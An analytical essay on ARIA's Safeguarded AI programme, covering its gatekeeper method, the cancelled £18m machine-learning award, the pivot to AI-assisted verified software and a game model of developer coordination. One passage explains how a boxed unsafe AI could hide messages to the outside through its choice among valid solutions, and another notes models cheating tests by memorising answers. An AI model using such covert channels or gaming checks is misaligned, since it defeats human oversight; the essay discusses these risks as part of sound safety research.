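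**Coherent reasoning** meant drawing conclusions from the model that don't contradict one another. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a storm tomorrow at 10%, the chance that a storm would bring down a certain line at 30%, and the chance of both happening at 5%. The first two figures imply that the third should be 3%, so at least one of the three is wrong, and nobody should base a safety limit on them.

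Exact calculation avoids such contradictions but quickly becomes impossible as the model grows. A grid with 300 components, each either working or broken, has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. Dalrymple suggested two ways round this. One is "amortised inference", in which researchers train a neural network on many questions about the model so that it can quickly estimate the answers to new ones. The other is to keep an exact algorithm and use a neural network to suggest where it should search first, so that a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer.

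**Safety verification** meant estimating the chance that a proposed action would break the specification, and rejecting the action if the chance was too high. Dalrymple accepted several grades of evidence, which differ a lot in strength. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10,000 and the AI simulates 1,000 runs. About 90% of the time it will see no failures and estimate the risk at zero. Under the weakest grade, an asymptotic guarantee, more runs would eventually correct the estimate, but there is no known limit on how many that would take. A method with a known limit on its error could show with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 0.3%. A proof certificate would give a firm limit without sampling. For the weakest grade, Dalrymple also wanted an adversarial search, in which software looks for the combination of unknowns that would do the most damage, because random runs rarely find it.

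**Policy training** meant producing the controller and the backup controller, whose guarantee had to hold in a wider variety of situations. The guarantees covered only a limited period ahead, and Dalrymple was mainly interested in harm the AI system itself might cause. He suggested also using the verifier during training, so that the controller would never spend time on actions the verifier would reject.

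Dalrymple expected some of this work to come from a highly advanced AI that would be unsafe to deploy directly. It would run in secure isolation and output solutions with certificates. According to the call, these certificates show that a solution is both correct and unique. The uniqueness requirement was presumably meant to stop the AI from hiding messages in its choice of solution. If 1,024 different controllers all met the specification, the AI could send ten bits of information to the outside by choosing one of them.

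### The £18m award and its conditions

ARIA planned to give the whole £18m to one non-profit organisation in the UK. Companies and universities couldn't hold the award themselves, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. Dalrymple's models for a university-affiliated non-profit were the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

He was strict about this because he thought success would be dangerous. A method that makes AI systems reliably meet any specification would work just as well for a harmful one. The organisation therefore needed a diverse board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing its technology served humanity. It also had to do its technical work in a secure environment to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and research ideas. By contrast, ARIA wanted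 most of the software from the rest of the programme to be open source.

The application form shows how much weight ARIA put on governance. In the June 2025 call, Dalrymple allowed up to ten pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine organisational ones. Applicants had to explain how they would prevent the pursuit of profit from distorting the organisation's mission, how they would choose and replace board members, and how they would prevent the inventions from being transferred out of the organisation in a later restructuring. Ideally, they would also have letters from prospective staff who had agreed to join if the bid won. ARIA required at least £3.6m of outside money, partly to make the organisation independent of ARIA in the long run.

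These were sensible conditions for an institution meant to last, but they fitted badly with the timetable. The winner would have had £9m a year from ARIA and two years to hire researchers, build a secure facility, make progress on four hard problems and produce a controller. A new organisation could easily spend the first six months setting itself up.

### The teams that prepared bids

ARIA began by inviting expressions of interest and offering to introduce people to one another. It then offered £1m for preparing bids, or about £200,000 each if five teams shared it equally. It expected each team to have the equivalent of one or two full-time people. Teams could spend the money on legal and accountancy fees for setting up an organisation, though ARIA doesn't always cover such fees. They could also have at least two 90-minute meetings with Dalrymple and Bengio. Teams that missed the April deadline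 could still apply for a meeting, though not for money, until mid-August.

By late June, ARIA had funded "a handful of teams", in Dalrymple's words. He didn't name them in the call, and none of them appear in the list of funded projects on ARIA's website as of August 2026. Awards of this size should appear in ARIA's records of grants above £25,000, but payment records don't show what the teams proposed.

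The teams had little reason to publish, because their only real deliverable was the bid. Dalrymple allowed applicants to publish their answers on governance, and ARIA kept the right to share general governance ideas among the competitors. The teams may well have worked out useful ways to govern a non-profit that handles dangerous AI, and it would be a pity if those ideas stayed in ARIA's files. ARIA could still ask the teams for permission to publish them.

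### The decision to stop

Bids were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to choose a winner by December. On 28 November, ARIA said in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, that it had abandoned the selection.

Dalrymple had told Ammann and Ant Rowstron, then ARIA's chief technology officer, that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that they could, so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. Ilan Gur, the chief executive, approved the idea in a call. Dalrymple's remark about the deadline suggests they decided around the start of October, some weeks before ARIA published its account. It's unclear whether anyone had read the final bids by then.

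Dalrymple's reason was that AI had advanced faster than he expected when he designed the programme. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had predicted. He now expected many of the capabilities that the £18m was meant to buy to "come online soon by default", so he saw much less value in a dedicated team. He didn't say that the bidders were weak, but he had met at least some of them, or had the chance to, and he didn't separate any doubts about the teams from doubts about the task.

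ARIA moved the money to tooling. Dalrymple argued that the next general model may soon make a specialised AI system obsolete, whereas a good proof checker becomes more useful as models improve, because they can do more with it. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the programme's open-source tools. A model rewarded for passing ten tests can cheat by memorising the ten answers. Training on proofs removes this common way to cheat, because a proof has to cover every possible input, though a model could still exploit a careless specification.

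The published rules allowed the decision, since ARIA had reserved the right to fund nobody. The two-stage competition also limited ARIA's loss as intended, as it had committed at most £1m of the £19m set aside for machine learning. The applicants lost more, because they had spent months lining up donors and staff for an organisation that was never created.

ARIA has since treated the cancellation as a sign of health. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) describes it as "pivoting elements" of the programme to strengthen its foundations and tooling. In the same report, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, writes that directors need the freedom to stop projects when things don't work out. This case doesn't quite fit that description, because the machine-learning research hadn't started. ARIA stopped it based on a forecast, so whether the decision was sound depends on how good the forecast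 was.

### How the forecast has held up

ARIA illustrated Dalrymple's point with a graph from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rates each model by its "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached roughly an hour by early 2025.

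At that rate, the horizon would have reached about eight hours by December 2026. By then, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept up with the trend. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann also cited MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks. Her other evidence was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that a new record of 174 was above that trend.

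So Dalrymple was right about the general direction. The timing is harder to explain. METR published its trend in March 2025, and ARIA opened the £18m competition two weeks later. Dalrymple knew the risk, because he had asked applicants to allow for general progress in AI, but a few more strong models over the summer apparently changed his mind. That's a legitimate reason to reconsider, but ARIA could have asked the same question before it paid teams to write bids.

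METR's graph also covers software tasks, while the four objectives involved other kinds of work, so the forecast has to be tested on each kind separately.

The decision to cancel looks most justified for finding proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A month later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). A new non-profit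 with £9m a year would have had no realistic chance of matching this.

Progress came "by default" here partly because a proof checker marks every attempt automatically, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts without paying anyone to grade them. Companies also want models that are good at mathematics and code for their own commercial reasons.

Even so, proving a theorem about fluids is different from certifying a grid controller. Mathematicians had already agreed on what the theorem should say, and its proof doesn't need to account for what a large neural network does in every situation. ARIA still regards part of the question as open. After turning to cybersecurity, it put £22m into eight projects to test whether AI can help to produce proofs for "production-grade software and hardware".

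**Building world models** doesn't have the same advantage, because a proof checker can't verify that a model is right. Comparing the model with past data may not reveal its errors either. If an AI's model treated two lines as independent when they cross a river on the same bridge, it could match years of records until a flood destroyed the bridge.

Better theorem-proving is therefore weak evidence of better world-modelling. Researchers could get more direct evidence by asking an AI to model real systems that experts know well and counting the important things it misses. They could also test its predictions of what happens after a deliberate change, such as a new pricing scheme, that wasn't in its data. Some of the necessary knowledge may not be written down. To model pharmaceutical supply chains for the programme, HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. A more capable model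 might conduct such interviews well, but somebody would still have to arrange them and judge whether the answers are complete.

**Limiting real-world risk** is harder still to test because the relevant probabilities are so small. If an AI puts the chance of a certain kind of failure at 1 in 10,000 when the true figure is 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 separate cases, so the tenfold error could easily go unnoticed. A good record on everyday forecasts wouldn't rule out such an error, since a model can be accurate about common events and badly wrong about rare ones.

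Trust is also a problem, because people have to audit any world model an AI writes. Ammann wrote that the programme's gains from AI still depend on "how aligned and reliable these systems are", and listed this among her open questions.

Better general models do not replace the original demonstration either. Someone still has to train a controller, certify it and compare it with good uncertified rivals. Certified controllers with monitors and backups are still among the applications Ammann would like to reach later, but the programme has not answered the sceptics' claim that such controllers would be uncompetitive.

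On balance, the forecast justifies ARIA's refusal to pay for a large new team to search for proofs, but it is a much weaker reason for dropping the other work. ARIA could have offered a smaller award for world models and risk estimates, which AI companies have less incentive to work on, but ARIA doesn't mention that option in its account of the decision. The larger tooling budget may make up for some of the lost work, because the interface teams are working on ways for people to find hidden assumptions in a model.

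### The jobs that lost their owner

The cancellation also left nobody to approve the platform's requirements in May 2026. The approval mattered because the machine-learning organisation was also meant to specify how its training loops would connect to the platform. The platform teams instead had to design that connection without its intended user. Ammann published her new thesis that May but didn't name anyone to approve the requirements on behalf of the platform's users. The cybersecurity teams could do this if they adopt the platform, though many of their needs will differ from those of someone training a grid controller.

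Dalrymple had excluded for-profit companies from the award because he didn't expect them to meet ARIA's standards for governance and security. ARIA now relies on frontier models instead, so it depends on such companies to develop many of the same capabilities and can't set conditions on how they do so.

The platform's code also lost its planned maintainer. Somebody will have to fix bugs, review changes and keep the proof checker secure after the programme closes. Ammann treats maintenance, documentation and the governance of the open-source project as unsolved problems. The planned licences would let anyone take over the work, but don't require it.

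## From industrial pilots to cybersecurity

The applications work had to produce something that people outside the programme would use. It continued after the machine-learning work ended in November 2025, but a few months later ARIA shifted the focus of the applications work from physical systems such as power grids to software security.

The original aim was a proof of concept that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Requiring both improvements made the test much harder, because operators already trade one for the other every day. A grid operator, for example, can make the grid more robust by keeping more spare power stations running, or save money by keeping fewer.

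The financial threshold was less strict than it sounds. Dalrymple's first thesis also gave it as hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which is roughly equivalent. At a 5% discount rate, £300m a year for 20 years is worth about £3.7bn today.

### Why a power grid suited the programme

In the August 2024 applications call, Dalrymple listed seven criteria and expected suitable areas to meet all of them. One was that the problem should come in a range of sizes. Dalrymple had described five steps in his thesis, and the grid versions here illustrate what those steps might mean.

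| Step | Possible version for a power grid |
|---|---|
| Almost trivial | One battery serves one house |
| Tricky, but solvable by mathematical analysis | Three batteries share a line |
| Useful, but routine for existing methods | A local network has a few hundred sites |
| At the limit of what is practical today | A national grid has a lot of wind power and storage |
| A "game-changer" if anyone could do it | Millions of cars, heat pumps and batteries respond in real time |

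Such a series helps researchers find where a method stops working. If they test it only on the national grid and it fails, they learn very little about why.

Grid balancing also meets most of the other criteria, including the requirement that a problem be understood and predictable in principle. (Dalrymple's list of candidate areas included weather prediction, which fits this requirement less well because it is so sensitive to small errors.) Grid operators have good reason to want guarantees, since a mistake can black out a city. They already use software to schedule power stations, so researchers can compare a new controller with an existing one.

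The remaining criterion was that the data be free of systemic bias, or that the team have a plan to deal with it. Meter readings mostly meet this criterion, although a model trained on homes with smart meters might work badly for other homes.

### The first-phase projects

ARIA planned to give each of about ten teams roughly £540,000 for 12 to 15 months. It invited applications from product developers, who would design a system for a particular industry, and from organisations that might eventually use such a system, which would supply data and feedback. Besides energy, ARIA suggested clinical trials, telecommunications, transport, supply chains and many other areas.

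In this preparatory phase, teams had to write models and specifications by hand because the programme's tools didn't exist yet. They weren't required to build a certified controller. Their test problems were meant to serve the whole programme, because Dalrymple promised that its AI systems would be tailored to solve them.

HASH, the start-up that also leads the interface work, ran SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. After 80-odd interviews, the team built a library of supply-chain processes and mathematical models of them, and identified and validated the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. According to ARIA, HASH is now working with industrial partners on systems that could reduce costs and deliver more drugs on time. This work is close to what the first phase required. To meet the programme's original aim, HASH would also have to show that such a system beats drug companies'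 current planning methods, for example by comparing late deliveries and wasted stock.

The SAGEflex project at Oxford addresses the top step of the grid series. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the award, it described an AI-based framework to coordinate millions of additional devices on Britain's future grid, including electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. The researchers also planned to develop workflows and benchmarks that could support quantitative guarantees.

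Such a system would need them because a controller that sends every electric car the same signal could cause the emergency it was meant to prevent. If a million cars each start charging at 7 kilowatts when the price drops, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts, about the output of seven large power stations. A useful specification would limit the chance of such a surge, however drivers respond to the price.

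### The choice that ARIA never made

ARIA never picked the two to four areas it was due to choose in July 2026. Early that year, it announced that it would not hold the second-phase competition. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a small number of teams that had made exceptional progress.

ARIA decided to cancel the competition before the first phase had finished, citing the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that the pilots failed.

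The pilots' test problems were intended mainly for the machine-learning work, which ARIA had already cancelled. The theory and platform teams could still use the problems, for instance to check whether the common language can describe a real supply chain.

### What it means to verify software

Dalrymple had considered verified software in 2024 and left it out. In the applications call, he described it as "highly suitable" for a simplified version of the gatekeeper method. But he thought the AI community already saw it as possible and valuable, whereas ARIA's mission is to change what people believe is possible. He planned to cover it in a separate call.

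By May 2026, ARIA was arguing that cybersecurity should be the programme's main focus because AI could make proofs about software much easier to produce and was also making attacks easier. In its call, ARIA gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

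An attacker needs only one security hole, so defenders normally have to find and close them all. A proof can rule out a whole class of holes at once. But ARIA limits this argument to attacks that work by sending data to a machine, and excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as reading a secret from a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks covered by the argument account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

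One of the call's example targets shows how such a proof works. WireGuard is a widely used way to set up encrypted connections between computers. An organisation that uses it needs a "control plane", software that decides which devices may connect to which others and gives them the necessary keys. The main security rule could be:

if device A can reach device B, the current policy allows it

The proof has two parts:

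the rule holds when the network starts

if the rule holds before an operation, it still holds afterwards

Together these cover every possible history of the network. ARIA's example has five kinds of operation: enrolling a device, approving it, changing its key, changing the policy and revoking access. There are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 such operations, far too many to test, but the proof needs only five cases.

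Suppose an employee reports a stolen laptop and an administrator revokes its access. If the software removes the laptop from the policy but leaves its key on a file server, the laptop can still reach the server and the rule no longer holds. The proof fails at the revocation step, so the programmers know where to look.

Nobody has to estimate how often laptops get stolen, because the rule must hold whatever happens. This makes the method simpler than the one for a power grid. The program's code largely determines what the software can do, so the team doesn't need a separate model of wind, customers or ageing transformers. The method still relies on assumptions. ARIA's example takes the encrypted connection and the system that issues identities as given, so a thief who tricks that system into issuing a valid identity can get in even though the proof is correct.

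### The precedent of HACMS and seL4

The best evidence that this approach can work comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the American agency DARPA. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional attackers tested several vehicles before the researchers changed anything, and again at the end of each of three phases. In the first tests, they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight and cut off its operator.

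The researchers then gave the quadcopter new software, about 80,000 lines of it built to a high standard of assurance. They proved that it was free of memory errors, which attackers often exploit, and that it would ignore all malformed or unauthenticated messages. The attackers had the source code and six weeks, but could not break in remotely.

In the second phase, a tougher test, the researchers added an ordinary, unverified camera program and gave the attackers full control of the part of the computer that ran it. A small piece of software called seL4 separated this part from the flight controls. The attackers wrecked the camera program while the quadcopter was in the air, but the flight controls kept working. The researchers also put verified software on a Boeing helicopter big enough for two pilots, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. According to DARPA, parts of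 the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the tools.

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. It has only about 10,000 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues report that its developers needed two person-years to design and write it and 11 more to prove it correct, plus nine on the tools for doing so. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code. ARIA's call gives a somewhat higher total of 27 person-years. On either figure, few companies would pay that much to secure a small part of their software.

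Proof did not make these systems invulnerable. The HACMS attackers had no physical access to the vehicles, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Fisher and colleagues also describe how John Regehr, a programming languages researcher, tested C compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. He reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. The verified part had none of the errors that he found in the same part of every other compiler he tested.

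Kathleen Fisher, the paper's lead author, is now ARIA's chief executive. The agency therefore knows this precedent and its limits unusually well.

### The eight projects

ARIA expected to fund three to six "Blue Teams", which build and verify the software, at £2.5m to £3.5m each. It funded eight projects with £22m, an average of £2.75m. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, according to ARIA. Containing an agent is much like the second HACMS test, since the aim in both is to keep an untrusted program inside its compartment.

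Fisher and colleagues, drawing on HACMS, advise against verifying existing code, because it's easier to write a program and its proof together. A team with an existing product can instead build a replacement, but then it has to persuade people to switch. Or it can put a small verified barrier around the old code, as the HACMS researchers did with the camera program. ARIA favours components that people can add to existing systems, particularly in critical infrastructure, where replacing everything is rarely practical.

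ARIA expects a typical team to have two to four people. It allows an average of up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle, which could use more than half of an average award over the project. If the first teams started on 1 September 2026 as planned, their first cycle ended in late October, and only one full round of attacks had taken place by early December. ARIA planned an interim milestone and workshop after three cycles, which would be around February 2027.

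The seL4 figures are a rough baseline for these teams. Its developers proved about 900 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, four people could prove about 420 lines in the six building weeks of one cycle. A team that verified 10,000 lines in a single cycle would be about 24 times as fast. Some code is much harder to verify, and today's teams have better tools than the seL4 developers had, so a small speedup would be weak evidence that AI helped, but a twentyfold one would be hard to explain without it.

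There is some reason to expect one. The call cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, in which off-the-shelf language models had to write verified programs from 12,504 formal specifications. They solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% of those in Verus, a tool for the widely used language Rust, and 27% of those in Lean. AI has become much better at proofs since then. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and writing a good one is a large part of a real security project.

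This is why ARIA also wants a separate "Red Team" of attackers. The proof covers every input within its assumptions, and the attackers look for faults in those assumptions and in the specification.

The attackers may be short of time, however. ARIA planned for one Red Team to handle three to five Blue Teams at once, and to attack all their systems in a single week of each cycle. With eight projects, the Red Team would need more staff to be as thorough as planned. The HACMS attackers, by comparison, had six weeks. ARIA's attackers can prepare by watching the teams build, and they can use AI, but if a system survived one busy week, that would still be fairly weak evidence that it was secure.

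ARIA was also still seeking more projects in early December 2026, when its funding page invited Blue Teams to apply at any time, with reviews every quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, listed the most recent deadline as 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. ARIA had not yet set dates for the next round. It expects to fund only a few teams this way and may fund none in a given quarter.

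### What a cybersecurity success would show

The switch to cybersecurity has advantages. A Blue Team can learn within eight weeks that its specification has a gap, whereas a rare fault in a grid controller might not appear for decades. Teams also don't need an operator's permission to experiment on a live power network. The results could be valuable even if the programme never returns to physical systems. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to check what each team has proved.

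But a successful Blue Team would test only some parts of the original method.

| Part of the original method | Would verified software test it? |
|---|---|
| AI finds proofs that would take people years | Yes |
| People write and audit a specification | Yes, but for the behaviour of software rather than harm to people |
| Engineers model an uncertain physical process | Hardly |
| A certificate limits the probability of harm | Rarely, because most of the security rules are absolute |
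| The system outperforms the one already in use | Only partly, because security matters more here than performance |
| Customers put the system into service | Yes |

A team could prove that the software controlling a hospital's backup battery always stops other users from drawing power when the measured charge falls to 50%. This guarantee would be useful and very reliable, but whether the hospital keeps its lights on also depends on the accuracy of the sensor, the age of the battery and the length of the power cut. The programme's language and probability certificates were designed to handle these uncertain quantities. Attackers who search for bugs in the code are unlikely to find a mistake in these quantities.

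HACMS has the same limitation. Its proofs were about software, even though its subject was vehicles and DARPA, in *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, described the goal as building "high-assurance cyber-physical systems". One of its last additions was a monitor that overrides the other controls to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, and the researchers proved that the helicopter's version met its specification. In a demonstration, malicious software planted by a maintenance worker or hidden in a camera could not make the helicopter leave that area. Proving that the helicopter could always turn back in time in a strong wind would take a different kind of proof, because that depends on physics.

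The two kinds of proof are complementary, though. A certified grid controller runs on ordinary computers, and an attacker who takes over those computers can override the controller despite its certificate. The original vision therefore requires verified software. Making proofs easier to produce would also help with the discrete parts of a physical system, such as the rule for switching to a backup controller.

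The new projects make good use of what AI can already do, but they are a poor substitute for the demonstration ARIA cancelled. HACMS had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. If the Blue Teams succeed, they will show that AI has made such software much cheaper and quicker to produce. That would be an important result, but it would do little to persuade a sceptic who doubts that anyone can write a trustworthy model of a power grid.

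Ammann intends to return to physical systems. She distinguishes the "scope" of verification (the kinds of systems it can handle) from its "scale" (how close the results are to real use). The first cybersecurity projects mostly extend scale. As the tools mature, she wants to widen scope, first to software that runs many processes at once, then to hardware and embedded devices, and eventually to fields such as energy, transport and medical devices.

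She gives no dates for these steps and lists another applications call in 2027 as an open question. The cybersecurity call allowed about 15 weeks between its opening and the start of the first projects. If ARIA opened a call for physical systems in January 2027 on the same timetable, the teams would start in April and have only about eight months before the programme ends. Under the April 2025 timetable, the second-phase teams would have had about 17 months. Extending some of the first-phase projects would be quicker, because those teams have already spent a year learning what their customers need.

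## How the programme's stated purpose changed

Even if the programme returns to physical systems, ARIA has given up the largest aim of the 2024 plan. In his "aspirational theory of change", Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would create a scientific consensus strong enough to make it rational for competing AI developers to use powerful AI only under quantitative safety guarantees. In May 2026, Ammann replaced this aim with strengthening societal resilience, chiefly by making it much cheaper to verify the systems society depends on.

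### The agreement Dalrymple hoped for

The consensus would work only if people believed that developers could confine frontier AI to systems with guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against "rogue AIs". They would also have to believe that this would take less than 15 years, and that the safeguarded systems would meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple was therefore asking for a long but temporary restraint, since developers could safely release superhuman agents once the defences were good enough.

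He put the current perception at 30 years and 3%. A successful programme might change that perception to 13 years and 6%, and he thought the reality could be even better, at about 10 years and 17%.

To show why these numbers mattered, Dalrymple modelled two developers who each choose between "safe design" and mainstream AI. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned, and 0 means an accident. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the rival's are the mirror image.

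| This developer's choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

This developer does better by matching its rival, whether the rival chooses safe design (0.66 against 0.51) or mainstream AI (0.28 against 0.08). Both matching outcomes are therefore "Nash equilibria", meaning that neither developer gains by switching alone. Both developers prefer the safe outcome, but they can get stuck in the mainstream one.

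Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each has to be confident that the other will turn up. If q is the probability that the rival chooses safe design, a developer should choose it too when:

0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q)

This holds when q is above about 57%. Good evidence that safe design works isn't enough for a developer who doubts that its rival believes it. This explains why Dalrymple wanted a public consensus, which would let each side see that the other had probably been convinced.

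### Where the payoffs come from

The 0.66 starts with the cost of waiting. Dalrymple discounted future value by 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate at the time. If AI produces value at a steady rate for ever, the share that arrives after the first ten years is:

1 / 1.0533¹⁰ ≈ 0.595

The other 0.405 would arrive during the delay, when developers keep only 16.9% of it. The total is:

0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405 ≈ 0.663

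A 0.6% risk of an accident under safe design and a very small loss for whoever comes second reduce this to 0.656, which rounds to 0.66.

The other payoffs depend on a 50% accident risk for mainstream AI. If both developers choose it, each has an even chance of winning the race. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0.1, an average of 0.55, and the accident risk halves this to about 0.28. If only one chooses mainstream AI, it wins 95% of the time. Its payoff is 0.51, which is 0.95 × 0.5 for winning plus about 0.03 for the cases in which the safe developer wins and shares the benefits. The safe developer gets 0.08, because it usually loses the race and still faces the risk of an accident from its rival's AI.

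Changing one number at a time shows which assumptions matter most.

| Assumption | Published value | When would breaking a safe agreement pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | 10 years | Above about 17 years |
| Value kept during the delay | 16.9% | Never, even at zero |
| Discount rate | 5.33% | Above about 9.5% |
| Accident risk of mainstream AI | 50% | Below about 34% |
| Accident risk of safe design | 0.6% | Above about 24% |
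| Second place's payoff under safe design, as a share of the winner's | 99% | Below about 49% |

The result depends mainly on the delay, the discount rate, the mainstream accident risk and the sharing of benefits. The 16.9% adds only 0.07 to the payoff. In this model, finishing the defences quickly therefore matters more than economic competitiveness, which Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning work to demonstrate.

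The assumption about sharing gets little attention in the thesis. Dalrymple justified it by defining safe design as "multilateralist", but a proof certificate can't make the winner of a race share the proceeds. Developers would need a treaty or a contract for that, and they would have to trust it for a decade or more.

An agreement would also be fragile under the beliefs that Dalrymple expected a successful programme to produce. With a delay of 13 years and 6% of the value kept, a developer gains only about 0.03 by choosing safe design if its rival does too, but loses 0.20 if the rival doesn't. It would therefore need to be about 87% sure that the rival would choose safe design. These beliefs still favour an agreement more than the starting ones (30 years and 3%), under which both developers would prefer that everyone build mainstream AI.

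The 50% accident risk is the weakest input. Dalrymple called it "minimally confident", because if the true probability could be anything from 0% to 100%, a guess of 50% has the smallest worst-case error. It is a reasonable placeholder, but also the kind of guess he wanted to keep out of the programme's own world models. If the risk could be anywhere between 10% and 90%, the model can't determine whether an agreement would be stable.

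Dalrymple has since become much more optimistic. In January 2026, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. His estimates aren't strictly comparable with the model's accident risk, because an accident in the model needn't mean extinction. But if mainstream AI had an 8% accident risk, a developer could get a payoff of 0.91 by choosing it while its rival chose safe AI, compared with 0.66 if both kept to the agreement. If both chose mainstream AI, each would get only 0.51. Both would therefore gain from an agreement, but each would do better by breaking it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

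The result is less bleak for players who care more about the distant future. Dalrymple also tested a discount rate of 1%, at which an agreement is stable if the mainstream accident risk is above about 9%. His new estimate is still slightly below that threshold.

### From consensus to resilience

Ammann wrote in the May 2026 thesis that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". Her version omits the two-player model and the plans for international workshops, research visits and information-sharing that Dalrymple had added in August 2024.

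ARIA had originally hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to provide access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. It said it moved the applications work towards cybersecurity because progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk "dual-use" AI, which can do both good and harm, might not become openly available. Faster AI progress doesn't fully explain the change, because AI that finds proofs more quickly should shorten the delay, and in the model a shorter delay makes an agreement more attractive.

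This reason fits the model well. If a rival is already selling mainstream AI, a developer that chooses safe design gets 0.08 instead of 0.28. An agreement is much less likely once the other side appears to have chosen.

Improving resilience doesn't require that kind of confidence. A verified firewall protects the water company that installs it whatever AI developers do, and even if a rival company refuses to buy one. The new aim can therefore be achieved one system at a time.

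The new purpose also covers less of the original problem. Verified software can make a power station harder to hack, but it doesn't limit how a developer trains or deploys its own models. Many possible accidents, such as an AI system manipulating its users, wouldn't involve a software flaw. Resilience was one part of the plan in the first thesis, which would also have restrained developers until the defences were ready. Ammann kept the defences but removed that restraint from the plan.

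Ammann's narrow definition of success is to produce "credible proof points" before the programme ends. These are applications that use AI and formal methods on consequential systems, and a toolkit that makes such applications possible. Her deeper ambition is to make formal verification cheaper, more trusted and useful in more fields. She expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme closes.

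She describes three routes to this impact:

- **Direct impact** comes from the verified systems that ARIA funds, starting with cybersecurity. Users can compare them with what they already have, so she considers this the most measurable route.
- **Ecosystem impact** comes from researchers and companies building on the open-source toolkit.
- **Discursive impact** comes from changing what AI safety researchers, engineers and standards bodies believe is possible.

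The last of these is what remains of the consensus aim. In 2024, the change in belief had to be strong enough for competitors to stake their businesses on it. Now it only has to encourage other people to attempt more, which is much easier to achieve but a much harder result to measure.

Ammann promises a "dynamic stance", in which the team regularly reconsiders what counts as ambitious. She sets no new dated deliverables for the rest of the programme, which closes at the end of 2027. This is reasonable because AI capabilities are so hard to forecast, but a target that isn't fixed in advance is a poor test of progress.

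### What stayed the same

The ambition for the common language has hardly changed. Ammann keeps the main requirements from the 2024 theory call and also promises a library of results about combining models.

In November 2025, ARIA reported that Dalrymple wanted to extend the toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware, groups of AI agents and "more informal knowledge". However, the first new demonstrations cover fewer kinds of system than before.

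In 2024, the programme already planned to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, but only as one of three demonstrations. ARIA says building the toolkit is the programme's "core mission" and that this "remains the same", which makes the programme look more continuous than it has been.

### A new director and a new home

Dalrymple became the programme's Technical Advisor in spring 2026, and Ammann took over as Programme Director. ARIA said in April that Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years, so he stepped down as director at about the end of a normal term. According to ARIA, Ammann had been effectively running the programme alongside him. Her background is also close to the new emphasis, since she has worked on hardware guarantees and on ways for parties that don't trust one another to check safety claims.

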